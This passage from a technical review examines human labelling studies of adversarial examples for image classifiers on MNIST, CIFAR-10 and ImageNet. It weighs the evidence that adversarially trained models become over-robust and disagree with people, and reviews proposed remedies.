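1. Take a test image, say an 8, and collect the training images of all the other digits.
2. Rotate each of these by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%, in many combinations.
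3. Pick the transformed image that is closest to the 8. Suppose that it is a 3.
4. Move the 8 towards this 3, within the permitted limit.

The transformations matter because two digits differ in far fewer pixels when they are drawn in the same place. The method assumes that people still see a slightly rotated or stretched 3 as a 3.

For the ℓ0 norm, copying the whole 3 would change more pixels than necessary. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore marked the pixels that differed by more than 0.5, grouped them into clusters and tried every combination of clusters. In their example, three clusters give eight combinations, but only one cluster affects whether the 8 looks like a 3. A generative network trained on digits scored how plausible each candidate looked, so nobody had to inspect them all. This halved the number of changed pixels on average. The finished images differed from the originals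 by a mean of 25.9 pixels, or 3.3% of the 784.

The ℓ∞ version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Every pixel moves towards its value in the target digit by at most ε, which produces the false strokes and faded ink described in the previous section. Jacobsen and colleagues also restricted the choice of target, for instance matching a 1 only with a 7 or a 4, because this gave more convincing results. They used ε = 0.3, while Tramèr and colleagues used both 0.3 and 0.4.

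A person can see which strokes matter and concentrate the permitted changes on them, so one author also edited digits by hand in a pixel editor, within the same limits.

### How many digits people relabelled

Forty people labelled 100 digits each. Half of the digits were unmodified test images, and the rest were altered images drawn at random. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. Everyone labelled 98 of the 100 unmodified images correctly, and over 90% of people did so for the other two. Carelessness therefore can't explain much of how people labelled the altered images.

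| Altered images | Limit on the change | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic | none set (25.9 pixels on average) | 55% |
| ℓ∞, automatic | 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞, automatic | 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The first two percentages, 55% and 21%, don't quite fit the 70% rule. According to the text of the 2019 paper, people reached the threshold for a new label on 48 of the ℓ0 images and for the original label on 34, with no consensus on the other 18. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, the counts were 14, 74 and 12. The percentages most likely include every image whose most common answer was a new digit, since Jacobsen and colleagues selected images by that rule when they compared models. One of their results supports this reading, because a network that correctly labelled exactly one of the relabelled ℓ∞ images scored 5%, which is 1 out of 21. One out of 14 would be 7%.

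With about 100 images in a set, a share of 21% is compatible with a true rate from 14% to 30%. The labels of individual images are even less certain. In the 2019 study, 40 people gave 50 labels each to a pool of 200 altered images, so each image received about ten labels. If 60% of people would relabel an image, the chance that at least seven out of ten labellers would do so is only 38%.

The gap between 37% and 88% at the same ε suggests that the program missed most of the possible label changes, so the automatic figures are best read as lower bounds on how many digits an attacker could turn into something else. The success rate also varied with the digits involved, and Jacobsen and colleagues warn that a single ε may not suit the whole dataset.

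An earlier labelling study shows that people's labels depend heavily on which pixels change. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people recruited online labelled MNIST digits, some of them altered to fool a network. The attack changed up to 14.29% of an image's pixels (about 112), and most of the altered digits stayed recognisable. But altering about 26 pixels to imitate another digit changed the human label roughly half the time.

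People's answers also depend on what they are asked. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people saw 100 altered digits that a network had misread and guessed which digit the network had taken each one for. On 73% of the images, they chose the network's answer more often than chance, although people usually still give such images their original label. People can therefore notice traces of a second digit without reading the image as that digit, so a study that asked them to guess the network's answer would overstate how often the human label had changed.

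### How often the models agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the relabelled images. The table shows how often two of these models chose the new human label. The numbers of images follow from the success rates above.

| Set | Images that people relabelled | Undefended model | PGD model trained at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic | 55 | 80% | 56%* |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automatic | 21 | 33% | 0% |
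| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automatic | 37 | 51% | 16%* |

An asterisk marks a change outside the limits that the model was trained to withstand. The PGD model wasn't trained against a few pixels switching from black to white, or against every pixel moving by 0.4, so Tramèr and colleagues don't count the results with asterisks as successful attacks on the defence. The 0% has no asterisk because the changes to all 21 of these images stayed within the training limit. People saw a new digit in each image, and the model failed to identify it in all 21.

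The results with asterisks are still informative. The PGD model's labels matched people's labels less often than the undefended model's did, even on changes that its training did not cover.

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of images. At 0.3, the undefended model matched people on seven images and the PGD model on none. If the two models were equally good, a seven-to-zero split in either direction would occur about once in 64 tries. The other two gaps are also too wide to attribute to chance, though only barely for the ℓ0 images.

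Comparing two networks does not show whether adversarial training caused the difference. Tramèr and colleagues ran a better test by training PGD models with ε from 0 to 0.4 and keeping everything else the same. As the training ε increased, the models disagreed with people more often on the ℓ∞ images. The same happened on the ℓ0 images with a second series of models, trained with increasing limits on the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels).

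In the first series, the model trained at 0.2 was already worse than the undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Yet PGD at 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6%, so the model tends to ignore meaningful changes even at sizes where it is no longer robust to PGD. This can happen because the program that made the relabelled images did not use the model. A threshold that PGD can defeat at 0.3 may still erase a false stroke that was not designed to get past it.

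### The certified model

A network from Zhang and colleagues is provably robust at ε = 0.4 on at least 87% of the test images. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 automatic images at that limit, including the ones that people hadn't relabelled. The network kept the original label on 96 of them, so its robust accuracy on this set was 96% by the usual definition. But it matched the human label on only 63 (Tramèr and colleagues give 60% in their introduction).

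The certified network agreed with people on 63 of the 100 images. A program that always repeated the original label would have scored the same, because people relabelled the other 37. The network changed its answer on four images, but this didn't improve its agreement with people. On the handmade images it scored 12%, which also matches a program that never changes its answer, because people had relabelled 88% of them.

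The proof remains mathematically correct, because it concerns only whether the network's answer changes.

Any model with a strong enough robustness certificate must disagree with people on some images, however it was trained. Suppose a model provably keeps the correct original label on 88% of test images, and people would relabel 37% of test images after some change within the same limit. These percentages add up to 125%, so the two groups must overlap on at least 25% of the test set. Each image in the overlap has a permitted change after which people see a new digit but the model is guaranteed to give the old one. If the handmade images were typical of MNIST, the overlap would be at least 76%. The argument needs no comparison with an undefended model, which makes it the most secure result in either paper.

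### Problems with the comparison

The claim that undefended models do *better* is less well supported, partly because the main comparison includes only images that people relabelled. A model that keeps its original answer on those images is wrong by definition, so the selection favours models that change their answers easily, whatever causes the change.

At ε = 0.3, people relabelled 21 of the 100 images and left the other 79 unchanged. A model that never changed its answer would match them on all 79. The undefended model matched people on seven of the 21 relabelled images, so to do better overall it would need to match them on at least 73 of the other 79. At ε = 0.4, it would need to match them on at least 45 of the 63 images they did not relabel to beat the certified model's total of 63. It may well do so, because the changes weren't designed to fool it, but the main table doesn't cover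 the images that people did not relabel.

The undefended model's scores also changed a great deal between the two papers:

| Relabelled images | Undefended model, 2019 | Undefended model, 2020 | PGD model, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 54% | 80% | 56%* |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The success rates and the PGD model's scores are the same in both years, so the images probably are too. Presumably the researchers used a different undefended network. In 2019 the undefended and PGD models scored practically the same, and ABS, the classifier built on generative models, scored slightly higher than either on the ℓ0 images, at 58%. Another robust model, designed to withstand changes to a few pixels, scored only 38% on the ℓ0 images, although they were changed in just that way.

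The two undefended models differ by 26 points, which is more than the 24-point gap between the undefended and the PGD model on the ℓ0 images in 2020. How an undefended network classifies these digits evidently depends on details of its training that have nothing to do with robustness. The series of models with rising ε is better evidence than either table because it doesn't rest on one pair of networks.

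The handmade images are limited in a different way, because their maker knew what the study was trying to show. This makes them a poor guide to how often digits would change class under other kinds of attack. The 88% is still proof that such changes exist, since the people who labelled the images had no part in making them.

Agreeing with people on these images doesn't make the undefended model safe, since its accuracy is 0% under ordinary attacks of the same sizes. Neither study searched for images with changes that the undefended model itself misses. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) did, by adjusting the internal variables of an image generator so that a digit turned into the next one up while a chosen network kept its original answer. In one example, a 4 became a 5, and the undefended network still labelled it 4 with 99.41% confidence.

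Tang and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change, and on MNIST they used a second network instead of people to determine the new label. Their results therefore can't be compared with the 80% or the 33%, but they show that ordinary training can also produce a model that ignores meaningful changes.

### A partial replication

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained new networks with the architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used. They tested the networks on 100 handmade images published by Tramèr and colleagues, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the human label.

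The undefended network scored 80.0% and the PGD-trained one 57.9%. This supports the original finding with new networks, which matters because the earlier result depended heavily on the choice of undefended model. The replication is only partial because it reused the first group's test images and labels.

Some details are reasons for caution. The undefended network's clean accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.2% for Mądry and colleagues. Rauter and colleagues trained on all 60,000 training images and stopped when the loss on validation data began to rise, so the validation data probably came from the test set. A score of 57.9% is impossible on exactly 100 images, so it must be an average over several runs, or the number of images was different.

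*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found a similar pattern in language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The counterpart of a sensitivity example replaces words with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and the counterpart of an invariance example replaces one word with its opposite, which should usually change the answer. Training one such model, BERT, to withstand synonyms lowered the success rate of the synonym attack from 36% to 11% but raised that of the antonym attack from 56% to 63%. Chen and colleagues assumed that the antonyms changed the correct answer, which they acknowledge isn't always so, and their result adds no evidence about human labels.

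### Attempts at a remedy

Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the images used in PGD training, and the resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits. However, the models trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended model.

A more direct remedy is to train on invariance examples with their new labels, but those labels are hard to get. Rauter and colleagues made 500 altered digits with the automatic method, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each. They compared these labels with the program's and concluded that the program's were unreliable. This isn't surprising. In the original study, people relabelled only between a fifth and a little over half of the automatic images, so neither the old digit nor the target digit can be the right label for all of them.

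When Rauter and colleagues retrained the PGD network with the program's labels, its robust accuracy fell from 88.9% to 17.4% and its agreement with people on the handmade images fell from 57.9% to 28.0%. The undefended network ended up with a clean accuracy of 7.9%, which is worse than always guessing the same digit. Some wrong labels among 500 images shouldn't reduce performance that much, so the retraining procedure may have had other faults.

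The results with human labels were better. Robust accuracy here is under PGD at ε = 0.3.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people, handmade images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then invariance examples | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and invariance examples together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

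Adding the invariance examples after PGD training removed much of the robustness the network had gained. Mixing invariance and PGD examples in every round worked better. Compared with PGD training alone, this mixture raised agreement with people by 13.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 9.9 points.

To decide whether this is an improvement, Rauter and colleagues weighted the two scores by how often each kind of attack might occur. The mixed model does best if invariance examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacked images. PGD training alone does better below that range, and ordinary training does better above it. But a real attacker wouldn't stick to a fixed proportion and could choose whichever attack works on a given model.

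It is also unclear whether the mixed model learned anything from the new labels. The same 500 images did not help the undefended network, whose agreement with people fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.9%. Perhaps the mixed model matches people more often only because it is less robust. Comparing it with a PGD model trained with a smaller ε, chosen to give the same 79% robust accuracy, would settle this, but the experiment didn't include one.

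The mixed training was also unstable. After 923 rounds, the network had a robust accuracy of 87% and agreed with people on 76% of the handmade images, clearly better than at the end. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early. Choosing the stopping point from the test scores would exaggerate the benefit, so the 87% and 76% need to be confirmed on other images.

Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, instead used a loss that controls the distances between images in the network's internal features. Accuracy on automatically generated invariance examples rose from 85.67% with single-step adversarial training to 87.80% with this loss, averaged over three runs.

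That small gain may not be an improvement. The new loss pulls each invariance example towards the original image and away from images of other classes. If people now see a different digit in the example, this trains the network to ignore a change it should detect. Ovalle and colleagues report no human labels for the altered images, so a higher score could mean that the network had become more likely to keep the original label. Their sensitivity test used only a single-step attack, which is too weak to establish robustness.

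Chen and colleagues reversed these distances in their text models, using a loss that pulls a sentence and its synonym version together and pushes the antonym version away. With one version of this loss, the antonym attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 57% after ordinary training and 63% after training on synonyms alone. The synonym attack succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 37% after ordinary training and 11% after synonym training. Accuracy on unaltered sentences stayed at about 84%. This is the most convincing remedy so far, but it relies on a dictionary of antonyms to change meaning automatically, and nobody has an equivalent list for strokes in a picture.

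Image researchers therefore still need human labels, and they can now collect far more of them. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits that lie between two classes for a neural network, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. They recruited 400 people to label the digits and discarded the answers of 154 who failed attention checks, which left 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, about six per image. People disagreed with one another on more than half of the images.

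Retraining on these answers raised networks' accuracy at predicting people's choices on the ambiguous digits by about 20 points, and most of the networks kept their accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits. In one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Wei and colleagues placed no limit ε on how far an image could differ from an original, and they didn't measure robustness. The obvious next experiment is to combine PGD training with a set of human labels on this scale, with 40 times as many images as Rauter and colleagues had.

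## Human labelling studies on CIFAR-10

The standard test on CIFAR-10 assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what people see. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of this size as imperceptible and expect human labels to start changing only at larger sizes, such as 16/255. Bartoldson and colleagues labelled images attacked at 8/255 and found that the attack had altered what people see in several per cent of the test set. On many of these images, the robust model had changed its answer in the same way as people, which counts as a mistake on the benchmark. The robust models tested on the relabelled MNIST digits had not changed their answers to match people's.

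### People on the best model's mistakes

The top-ranked network on RobustBench fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all these images and then the clean versions, 5,258 images each. They used a web form to label the images in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

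On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. Their clean accuracy was therefore about 85% if the 25% is relative, or 89% if it is absolute. Every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44.12% of the attacked images.

A rater can mislabel an image that still shows its original class, or guess the original class by luck. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They called the remaining 727 images invalid. They classed 39% of the invalid images as deceptive, because the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong class. The others were ambiguous, with no clear object.

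| Test images under AutoAttack | Number | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the original label | 7,371 | 73.71% |
| Model is wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.02% |
| Model is wrong, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |
| Model is wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |

The rule for validity is lenient. If two of the three people confidently see a dog and the third confidently sees a horse, the original label, the image still counts as valid. If each of the four raters is equally likely to pick "dog" or "horse", at least two of them will pick "horse" 69% of the time. The true number of images that no longer fit their label could therefore be higher than 727.

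But some of the 727 may never have fitted their label well. The rule doesn't require the raters to have recognised the clean version, and they got 11% to 15% of the clean versions wrong. The 2,629 also include 632 test images that the model mislabels without any attack. AutoAttack normally skips such images, so the raters probably saw them unaltered. If people and the model made the same mistake on a blurry one, it would count as deceptive, so the 284 deceptive images may include some on which the attack changed nobody's answer. The 284 also exclude any image on which the model and two people switched to the same new class while the third person confidently gave the original label, because such an image counts as valid. The number of images on which the model and most of the people changed their answers together could therefore be higher or lower than 284.

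The study had only three raters, and all three knew its purpose. They also knew the images had been attacked, and the form showed a running score they could learn from. Familiarity with CIFAR-10 and instant feedback would tend to raise their accuracy, while expecting to be fooled might lower their confidence. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into a public quiz so that others could add to the estimates.

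### The estimate of 90.46%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%. Nobody labelled the whole set, so they assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, and added the roughly 1,675 correct answers that the average rater gave on the other 2,629. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

The assumption is generous, because people make mistakes even on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. An error rate of 5% on the 7,371 images would lower the estimate to about 87%. These images are probably easier than average, since the model labels them correctly even under attack. However, some may contain changes that fooled people but not the model.

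The estimate also includes errors unrelated to attacks. The average rater mislabelled about 954 of the attacked images, but also roughly 300 to 400 of the clean versions, so about a third of the gap between 90.46% and 100% could come from small, unclear photographs.

Bartoldson and colleagues note that the 90.46% estimate indicates how often the original class remains visible in images designed to fool their network. It is not a measure of human robustness comparable with the model's 73.71%, because AutoAttack optimised every change against the model. An attacker who could optimise changes against people would presumably push the human figure lower.

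The estimate is close to the ceiling of about 90% that their scaling laws predict. They take this agreement as a sign that the remaining errors come from invalid images. This is plausible, but the numbers could easily have differed. Their more complex formula gives a ceiling of about 87%. Of the 10,000 images, 727 are invalid, so the limit would be 92.7% if those were the only unavoidable errors.

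Human accuracy on attacked images also depends on which model the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work on higher-resolution photographs, in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on undefended networks. Attacks on a network near the predicted ceiling might have to alter the visible object more often, which could lower human accuracy on those images to below 90%.

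### Removing the invalid images

A model shouldn't be marked wrong for not answering "horse" if the image no longer shows a horse, so Bartoldson and colleagues proposed deleting such images from the benchmark. Of the remaining 9,273 images, the model labels 7,371 correctly, which raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human estimate, calculated as before, rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

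One could also count the 284 deceptive images as correct, since the model agrees with people on them, and delete only the ambiguous ones. This gives about 80.1%, so the choice between the two corrections hardly matters here.

Both corrections can only raise the model's score, because the raters looked only at its failures. A full correction would also have people label the 7,371 images on which the model gave the original answer, and would count an error wherever people now saw another class. Without those labels, 79.49% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of agreement with people.

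The corrected score also can't be used directly to rank models, because AutoAttack produces different images for each one. A list of invalid images made for one network doesn't apply to another, so every new model would need its own human labels.

Even after the correction, the model performs far worse than humans. Invalid images explain 28% of its failures. On the other 1,902 images, the average rater gave the original label about 83% of the time, while the model never did. The attack left the object recognisable in most of these images.

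### Why the pattern differs from MNIST

In one of the paper's examples, AutoAttack altered an image of a horse so that it looked like a dog. When people and the model both label such an image "dog", the benchmark records a failure because the image's label is still "horse". On MNIST, by contrast, the PGD-trained model still predicted the original digit for all 21 images that people relabelled at its training limit.

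The two findings are compatible because the researchers chose their images differently. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits to resemble other digits without consulting the models they later tested. Bartoldson and colleagues started with images that the model had got wrong. Nobody labelled the 7,371 images on which the model kept its answer. Any invariance examples would be among those, so their study can't show whether the model is over-robust.

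Models may also become robust in different ways on the two datasets. The thresholds that protect MNIST models would destroy much of a photograph, because its pixel values cover the whole range. A robust CIFAR-10 model probably has to rely on larger shapes and patterns, so an attack that fools it would have to alter features that people also use.

The study didn't include an undefended model on CIFAR-10, so it provides no evidence that people agree more with undefended models on that dataset. It would be easy to run several undefended networks on the 284 deceptive images and count how often their output matches the new human label. A network that wasn't trained on these attacks might output "dog", or it might still output "horse" because of details that the attack left intact.

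Attacks on undefended networks seem to affect people mainly when they have little time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw images briefly and had to choose between two incorrect classes. They chose the attack's target more often than chance. The effect was clear in their quicker answers but not statistically significant in their slower ones. The raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study had no time limit and were still misled, which suggests that attacks on a very robust network change images in a different way.

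A second defence has produced similar examples at 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, defends a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions of an image and from many layers of one network. Another group had reported reducing its robust accuracy almost to zero. Their attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and in each round the 8/255 limit applied to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The group acknowledged the mistake.

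With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, and noticed that successful attacks often changed what the images looked like to him too. He showed two of the attacked images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, which matched the model's predictions.

This shows that such images exist within the standard limit for a differently built model, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Fort, who was defending his own method, selected both images and reports no count of the votes. The short list of classes also ruled out most other answers.

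If attacks at 8/255 can change the class of a test image, they can also change the class of a training image. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse after the 10-step PGD attack they used in training. It looks like something between a horse and a dog, but its training label is still "horse". Oracle-aligned training addresses this conflict, but it starts to blend its targets only above 12/255, on the assumption that smaller changes are harmless. One example doesn't establish how many training images are affected, and the training attack is weaker than AutoAttack.

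### Changes designed to mislead people

AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the model and isn't designed to fool people, so the 727 invalid images don't show how far an attacker could change human labels within the limit. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) did try to fool people in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, using an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 (about 25/255, three times the standard limit). They attacked the robust CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had published.

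They started from 100 random test images that the network labelled correctly and made two altered versions of each, both of which fooled the network. One attack kept the image as similar as possible to the original according to SSIM, a measure that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. The other made SSIM as low as possible within the same limit.

Ninety-nine people recruited online each labelled 25 images from a single group, so nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The images appeared at their original size and at two and four times that size. A second study, with 99 other people, used changes with an ℓ2 size of 6, twelve times the usual ℓ2 limit. People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Accuracy below means agreement with the original label.

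| Images | Accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Confidence, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Accuracy, ℓ2 6 | Confidence, ℓ2 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 4.45 | 93% | 4.31 |
| Attacked, high similarity | 79% | 3.98 | 89% | 4.37 |
| Attacked, low similarity | 36% | 3.04 | 57% | 2.97 |

At the same ℓ∞ limit, accuracy differed by 43 points depending on the attack. Handmade changes had a similar advantage over automatic ones on MNIST. Which study made the larger changes depends on the norm. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 size of at most 5.5, which is less than the 6 used in the ℓ2 study, yet the ℓ∞ changes lowered accuracy further.

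Sharif and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the original label. When accuracy fell to 36%, the other 64% of answers could therefore include guesses as well as cases where people saw a new object. Confidence also dropped, which suggests that many people were guessing. The researchers also edited MNIST digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. Accuracy on these digits fell to 3% while confidence stayed at 4.19, so people clearly read a different digit. On photographs, large changes seem to confuse people more often than they create a convincing new class.

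Both kinds of attack had to fool the network, so this study, too, contains no image on which a robust model's prediction stayed the same while people's answers changed. Sharif and colleagues concede that misleading people may be impossible at smaller limits. The deceptive images at 8/255 suggest that it is possible for some photographs, but no one has repeated the low-similarity attack at that limit with a comparable group of people.

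### Images on which the model keeps its answer

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) looked for large changes to CIFAR-10 images that leave the model's answer the same. His attack reverses the usual one by lowering the loss for the correct class, so that the model keeps its answer, and requiring the change to have at least a given ℓ2 size. An undefended ResNet-18 kept its label with almost complete confidence at every size he tried, up to 16.

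Five people labelled some of these images and could also answer "cannot tell". Their accuracy was 85% on clean images, 88% when the change had an ℓ2 size of 2.5, 63% at 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. A change within the standard ℓ∞ limit has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so this attack had no visible effect on people's accuracy at such sizes. The estimates are rough because there were only 12 to 23 answers for each size of change.

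The largest changes turned the photographs into coloured noise, and people chose "cannot tell" for about 80% of them. These images aren't invariance examples, because people don't see a different class in them. They show that a network can classify an image with high confidence even when people can't recognise anything in it.

Adversarial training didn't prevent this. A network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD kept its label on all the images that Borji made for it at the largest size. The undefended network did the same, so the result doesn't suggest that robust training causes the problem. People labelled only the images made for the undefended network, so the pilot can't be used to compare how well the two kinds of model agree with people.

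### Noticing a change

People can notice that a picture has been altered and still recognise what it shows. Redgrave and Czajka's survey of 330 people tested only whether they noticed alterations, and most detected those at 8/255. Participants first saw an example of a clean image beside one altered at 8/255. They then looked at bird photographs of 224×224 pixels and answered whether each had been altered. Each set of 50 pictures contained ten photographs in five versions: clean, and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

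These conditions make detection easier than it would be in ordinary use, because people knew what to look for and could compare several versions of one bird. They also identified most altered images at 4/255. The survey is good evidence against calling 8/255 imperceptible, at least on photographs of this size. It provides no evidence about relabelling, because nobody asked the participants what bird they saw.

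*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes this distinction in its definition of a successful attack that isn't limited by a norm. People must give the altered image its original label, and must not rate it as more modified than real images, beyond a small tolerance. In the study, 346 people rated how modified ImageNet pictures looked. They noticed the changes made by all six attacks tested, which altered colours or used image generators. The study collected over 34,000 ratings, more than twice the number of human labels that Bartoldson and colleagues collected. But like the bird survey, it measured whether people noticed the changes, not whether they relabelled the images.

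### A larger test of agreement

The largest recent study of how people *classify* images on which robust models disagree also uses ImageNet. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched an image generator for pictures on which two of four adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed with each other, such as a picture that one labelled a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten answers per image.

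Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images weren't simply unreadable.

The average score over the four networks has to be about 50%, however good they are, because on every image the two networks being compared give opposite answers and a person must choose one of them. Scores near 50% are therefore weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. They do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, and that each confidently gave many answers that people rejected.

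Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a further comparison by running 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The 14-point gap is sound evidence that robust networks divide the classes differently from people, though only on images chosen to be contentious for such networks. The comparison included no undefended networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training widened or narrowed the gap.

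## Studies in which robust models match people better

Several experiments that tested both robust and undefended networks found that the robust ones matched people better, the opposite of the result for relabelled MNIST digits. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose their images.

### Images on which two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, searched for pictures that two classifiers label differently, so that at least one of them must disagree with people. The search starts from random pixels and follows the gradient of a score. For models A and B and classes a and b, the score is

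c = min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

where p_A(a) is the probability model A gives to class a being present. The score is high only if A detects a but not b, while B detects b but not a. Suppose A gives 95% to "3" and 2% to "7", and B gives 80% to "7" and 10% to "3". The score is then 0.80, above the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. There is no original image, so there is no limit ε either.

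The MNIST experiment paired nine models in every possible way and used 20 such pictures per pair, 720 in all. Thirty people viewed these and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each picture, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give 0% to all ten. Agreement here means the correlation between a person's ratings and the model's probabilities, averaged over people.

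| MNIST model | Test error | Correlation, built images | Correlation, ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.47% | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Plain network, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 1.47% | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| PGD-trained, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 1.07% | 0.565 | 0.887 |
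| Capsule network, scored by how well it redraws the image as each digit | 0.29% | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian KDE (closeness to the training images of each digit) | 3.21% | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| ABS | 1.00% | 0.671 | 0.779 |

The first four networks are undefended. On the built images, the ℓ2-trained network did better than all of them, but the ℓ∞-trained network scored 0.459, within their range of 0.434 to 0.498. Adding non-digits, such as letters and scrambled images, to the plain network's training raised its correlation by more than the gap between the plain and ℓ∞-trained networks. The thresholds that protect ℓ∞-trained MNIST models probably help little here, because the search can set any pixel to any value. On ordinary digits, both robust networks were slightly behind the undefended ones.

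The CIFAR-10 experiment supports adversarial training more clearly. Golan and colleagues compared seven models on 420 synthetic images and 60 ordinary photographs, then repeated the experiment with new images and new people. The results were almost identical, and the table pools the answers of all 60 participants.

| CIFAR-10 model | Test error | Correlation, built images | Correlation, ordinary photographs | Correlation, all images |
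|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.37% | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| WideResNet | 6.22% | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.66% | 0.208 | 0.812 | 0.274 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 12.97% | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2, ε = 1 | 18.38% | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
| Gaussian KDE | 61.21% | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |
| JEM-20 | 9.71% | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |

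JEM-20, a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to judge how plausible they are, did not differ significantly from the two robust networks on the built images. The robust networks' correlations on those images were well above those of the three ordinary classifiers at the top of the table. On ordinary photographs the robust networks did worse than the ordinary classifiers, at least partly because they make more mistakes. They score higher than the ordinary classifiers in the last column, but seven-eighths of its images are built ones, so a test set with mostly ordinary photographs could reverse the order.

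The instructions also affected these ratings. In pilot runs, some people gave zero to every class for any picture that was not a natural photograph. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that each picture contained hints of at least one class, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. Some ratings probably reflect the class that a nearly meaningless picture most resembled, rather than an object that people clearly saw.

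### Why the search favours robust networks

Golan and colleagues searched for MNIST images in which both networks of a pair would report a digit. When one of the networks had been trained against ℓ2 changes, the images showed traces of readable digits, and people tended to read them as that network did. Pairs of undefended networks produced images that looked meaningless, although both networks reported digits in them. An undefended network can report a 7 with near certainty because of a pattern that means nothing to people, while an ℓ2-trained network usually needs a stronger pattern. Most of what people can recognise in an image made for both is therefore there because the ℓ2-trained network needs it.

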